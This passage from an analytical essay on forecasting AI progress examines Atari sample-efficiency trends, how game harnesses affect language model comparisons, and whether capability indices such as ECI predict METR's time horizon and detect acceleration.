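Over three years, the easiest of these trends gives three times the gain of the slowest. The C51 figure is the least reliable because the best result for that target changed only once in three years.

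Progress was also uneven. Agents improved only marginally for more than a year and a half up to 2017, including all of 2016. Then researchers began training agents to predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of just the average, and several advances followed quickly. Dorner suggests that the easy gains from earlier ideas had run out by the end of 2015 and that further gains required a new idea. A forecaster who fitted a line at the end of 2016 would have expected slow progress just before it sped up.

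In 2019, some researchers began to focus on learning from very little experience. Two of the leading results were essentially Rainbow, a 2017 agent, with different settings that improved its sample efficiency more than tenfold. At a doubling time of 11 months, a tenfold gain equals about three years of progress. Dorner therefore sees these results more as a sign of renewed attention to small samples than of new ideas.

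To achieve this gain, the retuned agent updated its network more often for each frame it saw, which in one version took 32 times as much computation per frame. If it needed a tenth of the frames, its total compute would have more than tripled. Measured by training compute at a fixed score, as in the previous section, the change would be a step backwards. Neither measure is better in general. Saving frames matters more than saving computation for a robot that wears out its joints with every attempt, but it matters little for an agent in a fast simulator, where frames are easy to generate.

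Dorner also looked at simulated movement tasks, in which an agent controls a body such as a two-legged "cheetah". The average doubling time for sample efficiency was 11 months when the agent received exact information about the body's position, and five months when it had to learn from images. If the trend for one walking task continued, an agent would learn the task from a single frame within six and a half years, which is practically impossible. The trend for images covered only about two years, and in many of the papers behind it, sample efficiency was an explicit goal.

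Weaknesses in the data could bias the Atari trends in either direction. The published learning curves rarely reached the scores that the same papers reported elsewhere, and this shortfall was second largest for DQN, which makes the starting point look worse and progress look faster. Leaving out MuZero may make progress look slower. Dorner couldn't find a suitable curve for it, but its very high score at 200 million frames suggests that it learned quickly. Like the compute figures, the frame counts exclude development. When OpenAI retrained its Dota 2 agent from scratch with the final design, the run took less than a third as long as the original, during which the team repeatedly changed the network.

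A better study would rerun the old agents and tune each one for sample efficiency. Dorner recommends this but acknowledges that it would take a lot of time and that many of the leading agents had no verified public code. Without such a study, we can't tell which agents could only learn slowly and which just hadn't been tuned to learn fast.

### Language models playing games

When language models play games, the harness affects how hard the task is. In February 2025 Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt at the video game Pokémon Red. Its harness provided screenshots, a way to press buttons and a place to keep notes. An independent developer then built a harness for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to play Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical game, and Gemini finished it in May. But Gemini's harness also read map information from the game's memory and gave it to the model as text, and it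 included separate helpers for finding routes and solving puzzles. Map information makes the game much easier for a model that often misjudges where the walls are, so the two runs can't show which model was better.

Google reported that Gemini's first complete run took 813 hours, during which the developer was still changing the harness. A second run with the final harness took about half as long. There was only one run of each kind, so luck may have played a part, but a twofold difference within one model generation suggests that comparing hours between projects can be misleading.

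Kaggle's Game Arena, which opened with a chess tournament in August 2025, gives all language models the same harness. The models received the position as text and had no access to a chess engine, and a model that kept proposing illegal moves lost the game. This ranks the models fairly under one set of conditions but doesn't show how well each could play with a harness that suited it. Running Stockfish and AlphaZero on one machine involves the same trade-off. Because the language models play each other, their ratings form another separate pool and can't be compared with Stockfish's.

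ARC-AGI-3 also measures sample efficiency, by comparing the number of actions an AI system takes with the number people need. Its small games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A harness built for this kind of game could contain some of what the player is supposed to discover. If so, the action count would leave out the developer's experience with the games, just as a count of Atari frames leaves out the frames used for tuning. Testers should therefore report results with both a plain harness and a specialised one.

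### A fair comparison, step by step

Suppose a new Atari agent, N, reaches a median human-normalised score of 1 after 20 million frames, while an older agent, O, needed 200 million according to its paper. The headline claim is that sample efficiency has improved tenfold. The numbers in this example are invented, but the checks below apply to any comparison of this kind.

| Check | Frames needed by O | Frames needed by N | Ratio |
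|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 200 million | 20 million | 10 |
| Use the same 26 games for both agents | 140 million | 20 million | 7 |
| Rerun both with sticky actions, all 18 actions, a 30-minute limit and the same human reference | 150 million | 25 million | 6 |
| Try 50 settings for each agent, on games outside the 26 | 50 million | 25 million | 2 |

The biggest correction comes from tuning, as it did for Rainbow. O's developers wanted a high final score, so they had no reason to look for settings that reached a score of 1 quickly. Choosing settings on other games prevents either agent from benefiting from 50 attempts at the test.

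The testers should then count compute. If both networks are the same size, and N uses half as many frames but updates its network eight times as often per frame, N uses four times as much compute in total. If the agents need different kinds of processor, the testers can report the cost and electricity use of each run.

Next, they should train each agent at least ten times on each game and calculate an interval for the ratio. If the interval is 1.3 to 3, N is very likely more efficient, but the original tenfold claim is not plausible. They should also compare the agents at other target scores, such as 0.5 and 2, because a method that learns quickly at first may level off sooner.

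In these tests, N needed about half as much experience as O to match the human reference on these 26 games, but used four times as much compute.

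## Whether combined measures improve forecasts

An index gives forecasters a longer trend to extend than a single benchmark does, because they can add new tests as scores on old ones reach the ceiling. The trend should also depend less on any single test. Ho and colleagues checked this by refitting their capability scale 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time. With all the benchmarks included, the best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year. In 95% of the refits, the rate was between 0.43 and 0.64.

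A steady trend can still give bad forecasts, for instance if all the benchmarks share a bias. Testing whether an index forecasts better than a single benchmark requires a separate measure for both to predict. Ho and colleagues used METR's time horizon as that measure.

### Predicting METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, measured the horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, with 170 software tasks that take people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, ran each model about eight times on each and fitted

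P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 1 has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one. This is nearly the same formula as in item response theory, but task difficulty comes from human timings instead of the models' own scores.

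The best models' horizon doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025 (95% interval: 166 to 240 days), from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. When Kwa and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified alone, the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspect that SWE-bench's time estimates are too low for its easier problems. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 1,400-fold at the 70-day rate and about 34-fold at the 143-day rate, so a forecast based on the wrong benchmark can be far off.

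Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicted the horizon better than GPQA-Diamond or the median benchmark. Its R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA-Diamond and 0.62 for the median benchmark. But they tested the capability score on only about ten models, and FrontierMath, which predicted the horizon even better, on only about four. By a rough calculation, an R² of 0.85 on ten models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.96, so the lead over GPQA-Diamond could easily be luck. They also didn't test the measures on the same set of models. A fairer comparison would use only models that have all the scores and repeat the random split many times.

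The bigger problem is that Ho and colleagues held out models at random, not by date, so newer models could help to predict older ones. A model's release date would probably predict its time horizon quite well too, since the horizon has grown so steadily. The comparison is decent evidence that the index and the time horizon measure related things, but it doesn't measure how well either can be predicted a year ahead.

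### One backtest

Ho and colleagues forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They extended the trend of 0.55 units a year to that date and converted the result to a time horizon. Their conversion formula uses 168-hour weeks, so 17 weeks is about 71 working weeks of 40 hours.

The forecast depends heavily on the trend's starting year. The main analysis uses data from 2023 onwards. Adding the sparser data from earlier years lowers the slope to 0.42 and reduces the forecast for 2028 by about 0.7 units. This modest drop on the capability scale converts to a time horizon about 13 times shorter.

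Ho and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on past data. They fitted a line to the best models up to the start of September 2024 and compared it with what followed. The line underestimated progress over the next year slightly, and by more when they included data from before 2023.

They attribute the error to reasoning models, which arrived that month, and say they chose the date to be as unfavourable as possible. That makes the modest size of the error somewhat reassuring. But this is a single backtest from a single date, and it doesn't include a forecast from any individual benchmark, so we can't tell whether extrapolating GPQA-Diamond scores would have been more or less accurate.

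### Detecting an acceleration

An index might also reveal a change in the pace of AI progress sooner than a single benchmark would. If several benchmarks saturate in quick succession, the cause may be faster progress or similar difficulty among the benchmarks. In principle, an index can distinguish these cases because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty.

Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data. In a typical simulation, 600 imaginary models appear over ten years, and at some point capability starts to grow twice as fast. Each model takes a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The program estimates the models' capabilities from these scores alone. It then fits a line with one bend to the best models and reports an acceleration if the slope after the bend is large enough relative to the slope before it.

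With moderate noise, the program detected a doubling within two or three months. Noise affected detection time the most. Detection took about four times as long when noise rose from half the baseline level to four times the baseline, but the size of the acceleration made little difference.

In simulations without acceleration, the program still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Suppose an analyst monitors 100 periods, ten of which contain a real doubling, and the program detects all ten. At the 38% rate, it will also raise about 34 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in four will be real. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

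The simulation is also easier than real conditions because its models take benchmarks at random and nobody trains for particular ones. In practice, a jump in scores could come from developers preparing for a type of test, and the simulation can't be used to estimate how often this would set off an alarm.

When Ho and colleagues ran the program on real data, it placed a bend in April 2024 (a caption in the paper gives March). Capability grew by 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 after it. The later rate is 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of their threshold of 2, so the program would not have flagged a change that they and others consider real.

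### Epoch AI's study of four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more careful attempt to answer the same question. Published in April, it looks at four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of mathematical ability, fitted to individual questions from several mathematics benchmarks
- a similar index based on version 2 of WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks

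For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves, where y is the measure and t is time:

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models can start higher and improve at a different rate |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one break | The data decide whether there is a break, and when |
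| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Growth by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at date t₀ |

A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. The researchers fitted each curve to an early part of the data (up to June 2024 for the ECI), predicted the later points and recorded the errors. Then they added one more data point, refitted the curve and predicted again, repeating this until they reached the end of the data. They had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. To test the ranking, they dropped observations and checked whether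 a different curve ranked first.

They also prepared the data in four ways. One of these interpolates between record-setting models, so that a company doesn't appear to progress faster just because it releases models more often. The main conclusions were the same with all four.

Progress on three of the measures (the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index) had accelerated relative to a linear trend starting in 2023. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models predicted these three measures best overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

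Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the exact growth rate can't be determined from the study. This matters more for long forecasts than for short ones. A straight line and a hyperbola can be almost indistinguishable over six months, but after a few years the hyperbola reaches infinity while the line is still rising steadily. Six-month forecast errors are therefore little help in choosing between them.

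The winning curve also relies on hindsight. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, so a forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for them. The study is good evidence that the trend changed, but not that anyone using these methods would have predicted the change.

The three measures overlap, so they are not independent confirmations. The mathematics index uses FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, which are all in the ECI, and METR's tasks test software skills that the ECI also covers.

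### Why WeirdML did not speed up

A single straight line gave the best forecasts on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests several reasons, and which of them is right affects how general we should expect the acceleration to be.

Targeted training is one possible explanation. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where developers have worked hard to improve their models. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because programs can check the answers. Skills that are harder to check may have improved more slowly. But WeirdML also consists of programming tasks with automatic scoring, so targeted training can't be the whole explanation.

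Another possible explanation is the test's unusual conditions. A model gets five attempts to submit working code, without external tools, and recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under such limits. The small number of attempts can't be the problem by itself, because Epoch AI's main mathematics benchmarks count only one attempt and progress on them still sped up. Perhaps a model can check a proof by thinking for longer, but has to run a machine-learning program to learn whether it works. Evaluators could test this explanation by allowing 50 attempts and a full set of tools. If recent models gained much more from these changes than older ones, the limits would be a good explanation.

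The most mundane explanation is that there is too little early data. The WeirdML series covers only about a year before reasoning models. Suppose that five record-setting models are evenly spaced over that year and typically deviate from the trend by 3 points on an ECI-like scale. The 95% interval for their slope would then extend about 12 points a year in either direction, so an analyst couldn't distinguish a slope of 6 points a year from one of 14. When data are scarce, a straight line also tends to predict better than more flexible curves, which tend to follow the noise.

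This last explanation probably deserves the most weight, since it would apply even if progress on WeirdML had in fact sped up. WeirdML is therefore weak evidence against a general acceleration. But the evidence for a general acceleration isn't strong either, because Epoch AI had no measure outside mathematics and programming that went back far enough.

### The trend since September 2024

In an update based on data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fits separate straight lines to the non-reasoning and reasoning models that set a new ECI record when they came out. The line for the ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year. The line for the 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises by 14. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, 14 points a year is a doubling about every four months.

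The update also gives a range that should contain the next record-setting model 90% of the time. For 12 November 2026, the trend line is at 168.0 and the range runs from 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, and Epoch AI's newsletter two days later put it at 174, a new record. This score is just below the top of the range and about five months ahead of the trend.

Some of this lead may be due to changes in the index. In September, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had Fable 5.1 at 166, and the November newsletter had GPT-6 Astra at 169. If the values at the top of the index had all risen by 2 or 3 points since the forecast, Fable 5.2 would have scored 171 or 172 on the September version, still above the trend but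 comfortably within the range. Checking this reliably would require running the September version on the new model's scores.

The range also assumes that the trend continues, and a new training method can break the trend in an index just as it can in a single benchmark. Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models was at 134 in mid-December 2024, with a 90% range up to 139. OpenAI released o1 that month, and it scored 143. Extending the same line to GPT-5's release in August 2025 gives about 138, but the actual value was 150.

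### April or September 2024

Ho and colleagues estimate that the pace changed in April 2024, which seems to conflict with Epoch AI's explanation because the first reasoning models came out five months later. A difference in method could explain this. Epoch AI fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models, so its trend can jump. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points higher, at 137.3 compared with 132.6. If the two parts of a trend have to meet at a bend, the steeper part must begin earlier to reach the higher level in time. Epoch AI's two lines cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards. We would therefore expect a sudden jump in September to produce a fitted bend around March or April.

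However, individual models' scores suggest that progress did speed up in the spring of 2024. The record rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. Counting only non-reasoning models, it rose by another 10 points over the next 11 months, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. On these figures, the rate of 6 points a year averages a very slow year and a fast one.

The year looks slow almost entirely because of GPT-4's score, which is uncertain. Its 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and the version of GPT-4 released three months later scored 121.9. If the first version's true score was also about 122, the record rose by roughly 5 points a year up to April 2024, and the spring looks less remarkable.

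The date of the speedup hardly matters for a forecast of the next year, because both analyses found that progress has been about twice as fast since then. It matters more for forecasting how long the faster pace will last. If the gains from training models to reason caused the whole speedup, progress should slow down again if those gains run out. If progress had already sped up for another reason, it might not slow down.

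### Whether an index escapes research attention

When researchers abandon one benchmark for another, scores on the first stop accumulating, but an index that combines the two can continue with the second. As long as enough models have been tested on both, the switch alone shouldn't change the index's trend.

It is harder to say whether an index also corrects for developers who train for the tests. Ho and colleagues tried to find out by comparing two groups of benchmarks released in 2024 or later. At least one of eight major developers had publicly reported a score on each of the nine benchmarks in the first group, and none had reported a score on the ten in the second. If developers were preparing for the benchmarks they report, or reporting only good results, models should look more capable on the first group.

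They did, but only by 0.12 units, or about two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year. When the researchers split the benchmarks at random many times, differences of this size often arose by chance (the average p-value was 0.22).

This is mildly reassuring, but with only 19 benchmarks, the test could have missed a moderate effect. The experiments with fine-tuned models also showed that preparation carries over between similar tests, so training aimed at one benchmark can raise scores on another that no developer reports. Finally, the comparison measures the level of the scores, but a forecaster needs to know whether the difference is growing.

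Dropping benchmarks at random can't reveal such a bias either. If most of the tests in an index have short answers that a program can check, most of the tests in any random half will too. Selecting benchmarks by subject is more informative. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. The 6-point gap between the two subjects equals about five months of progress at the current rate. An index with more mathematics tests would have put the model further ahead. Epoch AI chooses benchmarks partly because they are widely used.

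Combining benchmarks into an index makes a forecast depend much less on the attention any one benchmark receives, but the index still reflects the field's focus on certain kinds of task. If developers and test-writers both concentrate on mathematics and code, the index will rise faster than AI's ability at other work.

There are some signs of such a gap. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks from their own organisation, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two newer models, which lead the ECI, also fell short of the standard for an employee. Results from two months can't establish a trend, but repeating the tests for a few years would show whether the ECI predicts progress on this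 sort of work.

An older forecasting tournament suggests something similar. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 questions about AI on a public forecasting site. Participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because some of the non-benchmark questions had little to do with AI progress, such as several about supercomputers that mostly run simulations. Still, a forecaster could have been too cautious about benchmarks and too optimistic about the other measures, and an index made only of benchmarks would not have revealed the second error.

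### No direct comparison yet

Neither Ho and colleagues nor Epoch AI tested whether an index gives more accurate forecasts than single benchmarks. Kwa and colleagues extended their own measure, and the questions in Prieto's tournament didn't involve an index. The 2025 forecasts that Epoch AI reviewed were also for individual benchmarks.

An index can at least be turned into a forecast for a single benchmark, which allows a comparison. The ECI trend for the end of 2026 is 169.9, with a range from 166.2 to 176.3. WeirdML has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08 on the same scale, so the expected score is

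σ(0.08 · (169.9 − 145.4)) = 88%

and the range is 84% to 92%. Unlike a straight line through past scores, this forecast can't exceed 100%. But if WeirdML really hasn't sped up along with the index, 88% is too high. Ho and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that it may be better to extend a benchmark's own scores when it tests an unusual mix of skills.

To test this properly, testers would make forecasts from several past dates, using only the scores available at each date. They would recalculate the index without the benchmark they wanted to predict, then forecast that benchmark's record a year later, once from the index and once from the benchmark's own history, and compare the errors. They could also forecast METR's time horizon from the index and compare the errors with those of a forecast from the horizon's own trend.

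Even this comparison wouldn't give a clear answer soon. There are only three separate one-year periods between early 2023 and early 2026, and if the two methods were equally good, the index would still have a one-in-eight chance of forecasting better in all three. Testing many benchmarks in each period would help less than it seems, because a surprise like the arrival of reasoning models affects most of them at once.
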